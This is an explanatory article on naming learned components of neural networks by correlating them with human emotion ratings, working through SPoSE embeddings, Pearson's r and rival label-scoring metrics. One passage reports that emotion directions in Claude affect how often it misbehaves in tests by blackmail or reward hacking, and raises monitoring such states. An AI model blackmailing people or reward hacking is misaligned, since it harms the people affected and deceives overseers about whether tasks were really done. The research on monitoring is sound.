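# Labelling the learned components of neural networks by correlating them with human emotion ratings

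## Components, ratings and correlation

A neural network computes thousands of intermediate quantities between its input and its output, which are learned in training rather than defined in advance. Some of them rise and fall with the emotional content of the input, even in networks that never received a list of emotions to learn. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain the inner workings of such networks, want to name these quantities. One method, which borrows from psychology, is to collect people's emotion ratings of a set of inputs, run the same inputs through the network, correlate each quantity with each kind of rating, and name the quantity after the rating it correlates with most strongly. For example, a quantity that is high for clips people found frightening would be named "fear".

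*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to four systems. It compared 30 learned quantities from each system with human ratings of 2,180 short video clips on 48 emotion terms.

### What a component is

A component is a learned quantity that has a value for each stimulus. A stimulus is any item given to the system, such as a clip, a word or a story. A component vector lists a component's values for all the stimuli in a fixed order. In the study by Du and colleagues, each component vector has 2,180 entries, one per clip.

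Several kinds of object fit this description:

- A neuron is a single unit of the network, which combines its inputs into one number.
- A principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors (lists of numbers, such as a network's internal states) varies most, or varies most once the directions already found are set aside.
- A sparse-autoencoder feature is one unit of a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the first network's internal state from a few active units out of many thousands.
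- An embedding dimension is one coordinate in a short list of numbers that an algorithm fits to each stimulus, so that the lists together reproduce some body of data, such as judgements of similarity.

Single neurons are usually a poor choice for labelling. As Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, a neuron in a language model typically responds to diverse and seemingly unrelated inputs, so no one name fits it. Sparse autoencoders try to get closer to one meaning per unit by using far more units. Wu and colleagues used about 16,000 features for one layer of a Google model and about 131,000 for one layer of a Meta model. Principal components instead compress the data into fewer units. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) took one direction inside Anthropic's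 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words. The first principal component covered 26% of the variation among these directions and the second covered 15%.

The components in the study by Du and colleagues are embedding dimensions derived from the models' answers, not their internal states. A model received three clips, or written descriptions of them, and picked the one that evoked a noticeably different emotional response from the other two. The researchers gathered 7.1 million such choices from Qwen2-VL, which takes video as input, and 5.5 million from Llama 3.1, which takes only text. The Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE) algorithm then searched for the 30 non-negative numbers per clip, most of them near zero, that best predicted the choices. Each dimension summarises how a model behaves and need not match any neuron or direction inside it.

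"Unsupervised" here means that no emotion labels entered the fitting. The two model embeddings qualify, although the instructions, which named no emotion or scale, did tell the models to judge by emotional tone. The other two systems do not qualify, because the human ratings were used to build them. Du and colleagues had no human odd-one-out choices for their human benchmark, so they simulated the choices from those ratings. Wu and colleagues also correlated three learned dimensions with human ratings of words, but their algorithm used emotion labels to shape the dimensions. The work on Claude was supervised only in its first step. Sofroniew and colleagues built 171 directions from stories that the model wrote about named emotions, then computed principal components without any information about which emotions people find pleasant or intense.

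A method trained on a given set of labels can find traces of them in data that would not be grouped that way without them. Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, showed this with brain scans of 16 people who listened to happy, sad and frightening scenarios. A classifier trained on the three labels picked the right one 46% of the time, against 33% by chance. A clustering method that did not use the labels found only one cluster in eight of the 16 people. In the other eight it found more than one, but each cluster mixed all three emotions.

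### How ratings become a vector

Du and colleagues took their human ratings from Cowen and Keltner (2017), *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*. Cowen and Keltner started from 34 emotions that earlier theorists had proposed. They then searched the web with keywords for each emotion and collected 2,185 videos, according to *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025), a review of methods in this field. The clips run from 1 to 20 seconds, and 853 English-speaking participants in the United States rated them (Cowen, 2019, *Mapping the passions*).

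Two groups of participants rated the clips. Each person in the first group watched 30 clips and reported which of the 34 emotion categories (named emotions such as fear, awe or nostalgia) they had felt. Each person in the second group watched 12 clips and rated them on 14 affective dimensions, such as valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how activated the person feels), safety and effort. These dimensions apply to any emotion, and each had a nine-point scale with 5 as the neutral point. Between 9 and 17 people rated each clip.

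A clip's score for a category is the share of its raters who reported that emotion, so if six of ten raters report fear, the clip scores 0.6 on fear. Its score for a dimension is the raters' mean position on the scale. The rating vector for an emotion term is the list of all the clips' scores on that term, and the full set of terms is the taxonomy. Cowen and Keltner's taxonomy has 34 categories and 14 dimensions, which gives 48 rating vectors.

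Published descriptions of the category question disagree. Du and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 100 that was later converted into shares, while Azari and colleagues and Cowen's dissertation say raters chose all the words that applied. The second description is safer to rely on because Cowen ran the original study. In either case, the final scores are shares of raters.

Such shares are coarse, because with nine raters a score can take only ten values, and one rater changing their answer moves it by 0.11. Many categories are also rare. When Azari and colleagues labelled each clip with its highest-rated category, only nine of the 34 categories, including fear, disgust, awe and adoration, came first in more than 2.9% of the clips. The rating vector of a rare emotion is mostly zeros, so all its information comes from a few clips. In *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion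 Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020) tried to predict all 48 scores from the brain activity of people watching the clips. Their predictions consistently failed for envy, contempt and guilt, and they suspect that too few of the videos evoked these emotions.

Dimensions do not have this problem, since every clip is more or less pleasant and more or less rousing. But they are less specific, because an angry clip and a frightening one can have the same valence and arousal. Cowen and Keltner concluded that categories describe people's reports better than these dimensions do, and counted 27 distinct kinds of experience, though critics dispute the statistical method used for that count.

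The rated items can also be words instead of clips. Sofroniew and colleagues compared their principal components with ratings of 45 emotion words from an earlier human study, so each of their vectors had 45 entries.

### Pearson's r, worked by hand

Given a component vector and a rating vector over the same stimuli, the usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. Call the component's values x and the ratings y, and write x̄ and ȳ for their means. Then

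r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

where Σ means "add up over all stimuli". The numerator grows when the two lists depart from their means in the same direction on the same stimuli. The denominator scales the result so that it always lies between −1 and +1.

Suppose a component takes the values below on six invented clips. People have also rated the clips for fear (as a share of raters) and valence (as a mean on the nine-point scale).

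| Clip | Component | Fear | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 0.0 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 0.3 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| F | 5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 0.4 | 5 |

Subtracting the means leaves these deviations, and multiplying them clip by clip gives the two columns on the right.

| Clip | Component | Fear | Valence | Component × fear | Component × valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
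| A | −2 | −0.1 | +1 | +0.2 | −2 |
| B | −1 | −0.4 | +2 | +0.4 | −2 |
| C | −1 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −0.1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | +1 | +0.1 | −1 | +0.1 | −1 |
| F | +3 | +0.4 | −3 | +1.2 | −9 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.8 | −14 |

The squared deviations add up to 16 for the component, 0.36 for fear and 16 for valence. For fear, r = 1.8 / √(16 × 0.36) = 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75. For valence, r = −14 / √(16 × 16) = −14 / 16 = −0.875.

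The valence correlation is the stronger of the two, and it is negative, so the component is high when the clips are unpleasant. Ignoring the minus sign would lead to wrongly labelling the component "pleasant". Du and colleagues guard against this by adding "high" or "low" to their labels, as in "valence-low".

A negative correlation is easier to interpret for a dimension such as valence than for a category such as fear. Low valence means unpleasant, but low fear only means not frightening. A component that correlates at −0.5 with fear tends to be high on clips that few people found frightening, and those might be funny, beautiful or dull. Principal component analysis determines the line along which the data vary but not which end is positive, so two runs of the same analysis can find the same component and give r = 0.8 and r = −0.8 with valence.

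r does not depend on the units or the average level of either list. Turning the fear shares into percentages multiplies the numerator and the denominator by 100, so r stays at 0.75. Adding 50 to every component value raises the mean by 50 too, so the deviations do not change. A component in arbitrary units can therefore be compared with a share between 0 and 1 or a scale from 1 to 9. A high r means that two lists rise and fall together, but it does not measure how far they move. If the component's values had been 100.00, 100.01, 100.01, 100.02, 100.03 and 100.05, its correlation with fear would still be exactly 0.75, although the component would hardly have changed between the calmest clip and the most frightening.

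Squaring r gives the share of one list's variance (the average squared distance of its values from their mean) that a straight-line prediction from the other list accounts for. In the example, r² is 0.56 for fear and 0.77 for valence, so predicting the fear ratings from the component would leave 44% of their variance unexplained. Correlations look weaker after squaring, and an r of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance. In Claude, the first principal component correlated with human ratings of valence at r = 0.81 and the second with arousal at r = 0.66, which correspond to 66% and 44% of the variance.

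### What people want the labels for

The most immediate use of emotion labels is to make components easier to interpret. Without a label, component 27 of Qwen2-VL is a column of 2,180 numbers, and the only way to interpret it is to watch the clips with the highest values and guess what they have in common. Du and colleagues found that the component correlates with anxiety, excitement and fear, which suggests what kind of clip to expect.

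Monitoring models is a more ambitious use of these labels. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions in Claude affect how often it misbehaves in tests, such as by blackmail or reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task through a trick instead of doing the task. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues argue in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) that if such representations exist in all models and researchers can extract them reliably, monitoring them could give early warning of misaligned internal states. This would require labels that stay accurate on the text a model processes in use, which a correlation over a fixed set of stimuli does not establish.

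Correlating components with the same human ratings also lets researchers compare models, even though component 12 in one model has no particular relation to component 12 in another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, building emotion directions from labelled stories much as the Claude study had done. The first principal component correlated with valence at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to Claude's 0.81. In Gemma the correlation peaked by layer 16 of 42 and then collapsed, while in Apertus it stayed near zero through the first half of the network and passed 0.60 only at layer 21 of 32.

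## How a component gets its label

Du and colleagues collected choices from the models, fitted 30 components to those choices, and then named each component based on its correlations with human emotion ratings. The decisions they made in this process affect what a label such as "craving" can mean.

### Collecting the choices

The 2,180 clips can form about 1.72 billion triplets (sets of three), far too many to show a model. Du and colleagues listed all 2,375,110 pairs of clips and completed each pair three times, with a different random clip each time. The resulting 7,125,330 triplets are only 0.41% of the total, but every pair of clips occurs in at least three of them. A version of Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) judged them all. A version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters judged 5.5 million. By then, further judgments no longer changed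 how many components the researchers could recover.

Qwen2-VL received frames from each clip, usually one or two per second. For each trial, Llama received one caption, picked at random from the 20 that online workers had written for the clip. Llama's components can therefore reflect only what those workers thought worth writing down.

The wording of the prompt matters more for the labels. The prompt called the model "an expert in analyzing the emotions conveyed in videos" and required it to describe the emotional response each clip evoked before picking the odd one out.

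The researchers asked for emotional judgements, so many of the components unsurprisingly track emotion. The components can show which emotional distinctions a model draws when asked to, but they are not evidence that it sorts clips by emotion without being asked.

Du and colleagues gave the models no list of emotions, but asking for a description first may also have led the models to introduce emotion words themselves. A language model writes each piece of its answer based on the text so far, so if Qwen2-VL has just described two clips as sweet and one as frightening, those words will probably influence its choice.

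Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) used a more open task in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, the study that introduced SPoSE. They showed people uncaptioned photographs of three objects and asked which was least similar to the other two, without saying in what respect. The 1.45 million answers covered 1,854 objects, and the resulting components included "animal", "made of metal" and "red", although nobody had asked the participants to think about materials or colours.

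Models also have biases unrelated to the stimuli. With early versions of the prompt, Qwen2-VL picked the last of the three clips far too often. Du and colleagues fixed this by placing the clips between two blocks of text, which spread the choices roughly evenly over the three positions. Without the fix, many choices would have reflected the order of the clips, making the components noisier.

To simulate the human choices, the researchers compared the clips' lists of ratings by cosine similarity, which is high when two lists have the same profile of high and low values. In each triplet, they chose the clip outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. They did this once with the 34 categories and once with the 14 dimensions. The simulated choices have no noise or disagreement and contain no information beyond the ratings, so it is unsurprising that the components from the category ratings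 match those ratings almost perfectly.

Du, Lu and colleagues added human choices to the study in a retitled revision, *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion*. They collected 30,000 triplet judgements from 100 people and used them to measure how closely various models' choices agree with people's.

### Fitting 30 components to the choices

SPoSE measures the similarity of two clips by the dot product of their lists of component values: multiply the two values on each component, then add up the results. Two clips are similar if they are high on the same components. In a triplet of clips i, j and k, the probability that i and j stay together and k is the odd one out is

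P(k is odd) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [ exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ) ]

where xᵢ is the list for clip i, the dot stands for the dot product and exp is the exponential function. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the three probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example with three clips and two components, a sleeping kitten has the values (1.5, 0), a puppy on a busy road has (1.0, 0.5) and a car crash has (0, 1.5). The dot products are 1.5 for kitten and puppy, 0.75 for puppy and crash, and 0 for kitten and crash. Their exponentials are 4.48, 2.12 and 1.00, which add up to 7.60. The crash is the odd one out with probability 4.48 / 7.60 = 0.59, the kitten with probability 0.28 and the puppy with probability 0.13.

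In practice the choices are known and the values are not. The algorithm starts from random values and adjusts them to make the observed choices more probable. It looks for the embedding X, the full table of values, that gives the smallest result for

−Σ log P(observed choice) + λ Σ x, with every x ≥ 0

The left-hand sum runs over all triplets and is large when the embedding predicts the choices badly. If the model picks the crash in the example, the triplet adds −log 0.59 = 0.53. If it picks the puppy, the triplet adds 2.03. The right-hand sum adds up every value in the embedding, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of that total. Du and colleagues set λ to 0.0025 for both models.

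Their printed formula, like that of Zheng and colleagues, omits the minus sign before the logarithms. Minimising that version would reward wrong predictions, and maximising it would reward large values. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a successor to SPoSE, gives the consistent form used here.

Keeping the values non-negative makes single components worth naming. Dot products stay the same when all the lists are rotated together, just as distances between points on a map stay the same when the map is turned. Without further restrictions, endlessly many embeddings would therefore predict the choices equally well, each with different components, and there would be no reason to name one set rather than another. Most rotations produce negative values, so the restriction rules them out. It also gives zero a natural meaning, because a value can then stand for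 the degree to which some aspect of meaning is present, as Zheng and colleagues explain. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, use the same restriction in a more general method because it favours components that add up like parts and are often easier to interpret.

Sparsity comes mostly from the penalty λ. A value above zero has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, so most clips end up near zero on most components. For Qwen2-VL, Du and colleagues found that one to four components per clip were enough to keep 95–99% of the full embedding's accuracy. Sparse components suit emotion labels because most clips also score zero on most emotion categories.

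The penalty has the side effect of merging similar components. Suppose two components are identical and two clips each have the value 1 on both. Together, the components add 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 to the clips' similarity, and the penalty is 2λ for each clip. A single component on which each clip has the value √2 ≈ 1.41 adds the same 2, but the penalty is only 1.41λ for each clip. Zheng and colleagues point out that SPoSE can therefore fuse two components that are distinct but very similar. If a model represents frightening and horrifying clips in almost the same way, one component may cover both, and a single emotion word will describe it only in part.

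Du and colleagues chose 30 components after fitting embeddings of different sizes and finding that predictions of choices the algorithm had not seen stopped improving at about that number. They used this size for all four systems, including the human one built from only 14 ratings per clip. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 components and discarded those with very small average values, which left 49. Muttenthaler and colleagues criticise such cut-offs as arbitrary and select components by a statistical test instead. The number of components matters for labelling because, as Mahner and colleagues note, too few may merge distinct factors, while too many may split a coherent one or fit noise. The figure of 30 therefore reflects how finely the embedding summarises the choices, not how many emotions a model can tell apart.

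The embedding summarizes the choices well. Qwen2-VL does not always answer the same triplet the same way, so no model could predict its choices perfectly. The embedding captured about 92% of the variance in Qwen2-VL's held-out choices that a model could explain.

A component summarizes the model's answers, not its internal states. Du and colleagues worked from answers partly because the internals of many commercial models are closed, and because even in an open model it is hard to know which layer to examine. As a result, a component describes a pattern in the answers to one prompt about one set of clips, and researchers cannot look up component 9 inside the network while it performs another task.

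### From correlations to a name

Once the components exist, the labelling rule is mechanical:

1. Correlate the component's 2,180 values with each of the 48 rating vectors.
2. Rank the 48 terms by the absolute value of r.
3. Keep the top term. If its absolute r is at least 0.1 higher than that of the next term, stop.
4. Otherwise keep the next term too, and compare it with the one after it in the same way. Stop at three terms.
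5. Add "-high" to a term if its r is positive and "-low" if it is negative.

Du and colleagues call a component "interpretable" if its correlation with any of the terms is above 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variance.

Four of Qwen2-VL's components show how differently the rule can turn out. The last column gives r² for the top term.

| Component | Published terms and r | Gaps between neighbouring terms | Terms the rule keeps | Variance |
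|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | craving 0.794 | at least 0.1 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 | aesthetic appreciation 0.672, calmness 0.594 | 0.078, then at least 0.1 | 2 | 45% |
| 25 | romance 0.199, control 0.196, safety 0.194 | 0.003, then 0.002 | 3 | 4% |
| 8 | contempt 0.053, dominance 0.051 | 0.002, then at most 0.051 | 3 | 0.3% |

Component 9 is the clearest case. Its label has only one term, craving, so under the rule the runner-up must have an absolute r of 0.694 or less. Component 1 keeps calmness because calmness has a correlation of 0.594, which is within 0.1 of the highest, 0.672. Both correlations are substantial, so a reader can reasonably expect Component 1 to correspond to calm and beautiful scenes.

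Component 25 is labelled "romance, control-high, safety-high". Its three correlations lie within 0.005 of each other, so the terms are practically tied, and a few different raters could have put another one first. Each term accounts for about 4% of the variance. The label carries far less information about the component than "craving" does, although it sounds more detailed.

Component 8 is the only one of Qwen2-VL's 30 components that fails the interpretability test, but the published list still includes terms for it. The list has two terms, although the stated rule should have kept three. Dominance has an absolute correlation of 0.051, and a third term could not be 0.1 lower because an absolute correlation cannot be less than zero. The study does not explain the discrepancy.

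The fixed gap of 0.1 gives weak components long names. If the best correlation is below 0.1, the rule always keeps three terms. A name with several terms can therefore mean that the component matches several emotions well, like component 10 (romance at 0.610 and sexual desire at 0.598), or that it matches nothing in particular, like component 25. The difference matters when researchers count labels that mix categories with dimensions and interpret them as blends.

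The rule also compares each term with the one ranked just above it, not with the top term, so the last term's correlation can be much weaker than the first's. Llama's component 13, for example, gets empathic pain (0.362), sympathy (0.283) and control (−0.219). Control stays in the label even though its correlation is 0.143 weaker than empathic pain's in absolute value.

In practice, the suffixes appear only on dimensions, because every negative correlation in the published list is with a dimension. Component 24 of Qwen2-VL, for example, has r = 0.360 with fear, −0.357 with safety and −0.354 with control, and is labelled "fear, safety-low, control-low". No label such as "fear-low" appears. Sparsity probably explains this. If a component is active on 5% of the clips and a category applies to a different 5%, r is still only about −0.05, because both are near zero on the other 90%. Dimensions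 vary across all the clips, so they can produce much stronger negative correlations.

Because the rule labels each component separately, several components can receive the same name. Romance is the top term for components 2, 10 and 25 of Qwen2-VL, with correlations of 0.538, 0.610 and 0.199. When the study discusses individual components, it gives their names without the correlations, so a reader cannot tell a strong match from a weak one.

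### The argument behind a label

A correlation is a fact about two lists of numbers. To get from "component 9 correlates with craving ratings at 0.794" to "component 9 represents craving in Qwen2-VL", one has to accept an argument with five premises:

1. The match is not due to chance.
2. Nothing else about the clips explains the match.
3. The component is a stable unit, which would turn up again if the researchers repeated the fit.
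4. The list of terms was not missing a better one.
5. The model uses the component in the way the name implies.

If any of these is false, the correlation may be perfectly correct and the label still wrong.

Chance is very unlikely to explain component 9's match, since two unrelated lists of 2,180 values would practically never correlate at 0.794. Weak matches are more likely to be due to chance. The labelling rule picks the best of 48 correlations for each of 30 components, or 1,440 correlations per system, and the best of many correlations tends to look strong even when all of them are noise. The rule includes no significance test. In the revision, Du and colleagues report which components pass various thresholds with correlations that are also statistically significant, after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives. This helps with chance but not with the other premises,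 because a significant correlation can still have an uninteresting cause.

For component 9, such a cause might be food. If most of the clips that make people feel craving show food, a component that responds only to food will still correlate with craving. The emotional prompt makes this less likely but does not rule it out, especially since Qwen2-VL also had to describe the content of each clip before choosing. One could test this with clips of food that nobody wants to eat. If component 9 stayed high on them, "food" would be the better label.

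Du and colleagues compared the Qwen2-VL embedding with visual features, 73 semantic concepts and a measure of motion to see which best matched the brain activity of people watching the clips. The label, however, depends on whether a component still correlates with an emotion rating after controlling for the content of the clips, which they did not test.

SPoSE starts from random values, so different runs can produce different components. Zheng and colleagues repeated their fit 11 times and got between 47 and 50 components. For any two fits, about 39 components matched with a correlation of 0.8 or more, and roughly ten had no close counterpart. A label for one of those ten would describe the result of a single run. Du and colleagues repeated their fits ten times for each system and report that the components were highly reproducible.

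The rule always returns a name, so it is easy to overlook that the right term may be missing from the list. It ranks 48 terms and keeps at least one, however poor the best match is. Du and colleagues describe a component in both models that responds to cute animals, and the rule labels it "adoration", with r = 0.590 for Llama and 0.632 for Qwen2-VL. "Cuteness" might fit better, but it can't be tested because it is not among the 48 terms. Zheng and colleagues had far more to choose from when they interpreted their object components, using 5,929 properties that people had listed for everyday objects. The low correlations for component 8 may mean that the list lacks the right term or that the component is noise, and the correlations alone are not enough to tell which.

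The premise that the model uses these components has some support, because they were learned by predicting Qwen2-VL's choices. Qwen2-VL tends to group a clip that has a high value on component 9 with others that are high on it. However, this tendency was found with one task and one prompt, so it does not show that anything like component 9 plays a part when the same model captions a video or answers a question about one. Du and colleagues also edited clips by changing component values, but a separate video generator produced the edits, so this did not change anything inside Qwen2-VL.

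A higher correlation supports some of the five premises more than others. It is strong evidence against chance. It also limits how much better a missing term could fit, although at 0.794 craving leaves 37% of the variance in component 9 unexplained. It is much weaker evidence against the explanation that the component detects food, because a pure food detector would also correlate strongly with craving if food and craving almost always occur together in the clips. It provides no evidence about what the model does outside the odd-one-out task, because every number in the correlation comes from that task or from the human raters.

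## Why Pearson correlation and not another score

A good label predicts both where a component is active and where it is inactive. "Fear" is a poor name for a component that stays at zero on half of the frightening clips, or for one that is high on many clips that frighten nobody. The main reason to prefer Pearson's r is that it detects both faults, while several popular scores detect only one.

### A neuron that responds to pets

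Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use an imaginary neuron that is active only on pets to illustrate the problem. The six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so "pet" is the right label, "dog" and "cat" are too specific, and "animal" is too general.

Three simple scores treat both the neuron and the label as yes-or-no values:

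- Recall is the share of the neuron's active images that the label covers.
- Precision is the share of the images covered by the label on which the neuron is active.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that are both active and covered, divided by the number that are either.

Pearson's r does not exist for "animal" on these six images. They all show animals, so the label never varies and the formula divides zero by zero. Adding six images without animals, such as furniture, solves this and leaves the other three scores unchanged. The twelve images then give these values:

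| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

For "dog", the products of the deviations add up to 1.5, and the squared deviations add up to 2.25 for the neuron and 1.67 for the label. So r = 1.5 / √(2.25 × 1.67) = 0.77. For "animal" the numerator is also 1.5, but the label's squared deviations add up to 3, which lowers r to 0.58.

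Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", so someone using it alone could not tell the right label from one that is too general. Precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet". Only IoU and r rank "pet" above every other label.

r also depends on the rest of the test set. With 994 images of furniture instead of six, r rises to 0.71 for "animal" and 0.82 for "dog", even though the neuron and the labels are the same. Comparing correlations from different sets of stimuli is therefore risky.

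### Eighteen scores and two tests

Oikarinen and colleagues show that almost all published ways of scoring a label compute one number from two lists, the component vector and a list of how strongly the label applies to each input. In the emotion studies, the second list is the rating vector. Network Dissection, a method for naming neurons in vision models that Bau and colleagues published in 2017, also has this form. It computes IoU pixel by pixel, comparing the regions where a neuron is highly active with the regions that annotators marked as showing a concept.

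The study ran two tests on 18 scores, each imitating one of the two ways a label can be wrong. The missing-labels test starts from the correct concept and deletes half of its positive labels at random, like replacing "pet" with "dog". The extra-labels test adds positive labels at random until there are twice as many, like replacing "pet" with "animal". A sound score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in each test. The tests used real neurons from image classifiers and GPT-2 language models, and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

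They also compared the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and measured how well the correct pairings ranked above the wrong ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. It is 1 if every correct pairing outscores every wrong one, and close to 0 for random guesses. AUPRC is also one of the 18 scores they compared. As a score, it measures how well a label's values pick out the inputs on which a neuron is active.

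The table gives the results for 11 of the scores. The middle columns show the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell, and the last column shows the mean AUPRC over ten sets of neurons with known functions.

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
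| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Pearson's r, top and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |

The top five passed both tests, and none of the other 13 clearly did. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

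Of the five scores, Pearson's r suits emotion ratings best. F1 and IoU need yes-or-no values, so someone must choose how high a component has to be to count as active and what share of raters makes a clip frightening. A clip that 60% of raters found frightening could then count the same as one that frightened everybody. Thresholds are even harder to choose for affective dimensions such as valence, because no point on a nine-point scale marks where valence begins. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that such thresholds explain why the yes-or-no scores did somewhat worse on neurons with known functions.

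Cosine similarity needs no thresholds, but it changes when every value rises by the same amount. When the researchers added 1 to all the activations of one set of neurons, the AUPRC for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, according to their results table, while the other scores did not change. Emotion labels would be affected too. In the first section's example of six invented clips, the component correlates with valence at −0.875, but their cosine similarity is +0.56 because all the valence ratings are positive. Pearson's r is the cosine similarity of the two lists after subtracting their means, so adding a constant to either list does not change it.

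The evidence for Pearson's r is weaker for emotion ratings than the table suggests. Both tests used yes-or-no labels, whereas emotion ratings are graded. In the three comparisons on known neurons that clearly used graded labels, which came from another AI model, AUPRC did best and Pearson's r came second. Most of the known neurons were output neurons, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may behave differently. The study compares scores and shows that r falls when a correct label gets worse, but it doesn't establish how high r must be before a label can be trusted.

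### Why rare concepts defeat rank correlation and AUC

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and then computes Pearson's r on the ranks. It is a common choice for skewed data, but its score was only 0.09 because most concepts are absent from most inputs.

Suppose that 1% of clips are frightening and that a component is high on exactly those clips. On the other 99%, its values vary between, say, 0.001 and 0.009. These differences barely affect Pearson's r. Ranking spreads them over 99% of the scale, putting 0.001 and 0.009 almost as far apart as the calmest clip and the most frightening one. The rank correlation with a yes-or-no fear label is only 0.17, even though the component detects fear perfectly. It would be 0.87 if half of the clips were frightening.

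The results for known neurons fit this explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues trained one model to detect features of birds, such as wing colour, that each appeared in at least 5% of the images. Spearman's correlation had an AUPRC of 0.42 on that model. On the output neurons of a classifier whose classes each covered 0.1% of the images, its AUPRC was 0.002, while Pearson's was above 0.99.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, fails for a related reason. It is the probability that a label's value is higher for a random active input than for a random inactive one, with ties counting half. If a component is active on ten of 10,000 inputs and a label covers those ten and ten others, half of the label's positive predictions are wrong. But each active input has a higher label value than 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive inputs and ties with the other ten, so AUC is 0.9995.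 Accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and component agree, is 0.999, while Pearson's r is 0.71.

The many small values of a sparse component can dominate a rank correlation, and many emotion categories are rare enough for this to matter. Ratings of exactly zero share one rank, which reduces the problem somewhat but doesn't remove it.

### Why top examples favour labels that are too general

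The most common way to check a label is to see whether it fits the inputs on which the component is highest. This measures only recall. The pets neuron's top images are two dogs and a cat, and "animal" fits all three. The label is too broad because it also fits the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, but the check misses this because they are not among the top images.

Du and colleagues illustrate each component with its label and the six video frames with the highest values. The labels come from correlations across all 2,180 clips, not from these frames. But checking a label against the frames can only show whether it is too specific or entirely wrong. Six frames of cute animals, for example, would fit "adoration", "joy" and "animals" equally well.

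Mixing in a few random inputs has not helped much in past work on automated labelling. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its explanation. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations on ten text excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

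In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored 0.8 or more. The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. The mean F1 was 0.56. The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1, but a strong correlation was unlikely because all the explanations scored between 0.8 and 1.

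Huang and colleagues show how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but this can only affect the score if a test excerpt contains "2001". If 1% of the excerpts in the corpus do, a random sample of five will include at least one about 5% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵). The other 95% of the time, the mistake doesn't change the score.

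The table above shows the same weakness. Pearson's r passed the extra-labels test when computed over all inputs, but when computed over 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, it decreased for only 60% of neurons.

Labels that people or models write from top examples can have the opposite problem, which is that they are too specific to fit weaker activations. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked online workers which images contained the concept named in a label, and correlated the answers with the neurons' activations. Methods that used language models to write descriptions did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because descriptions based on the strongest activations are too specific. The best method, which fits its labels to the whole range of activations, reached a mean r of only about 0.15 to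 0.24, depending on the model and on how the researchers combined the answers.

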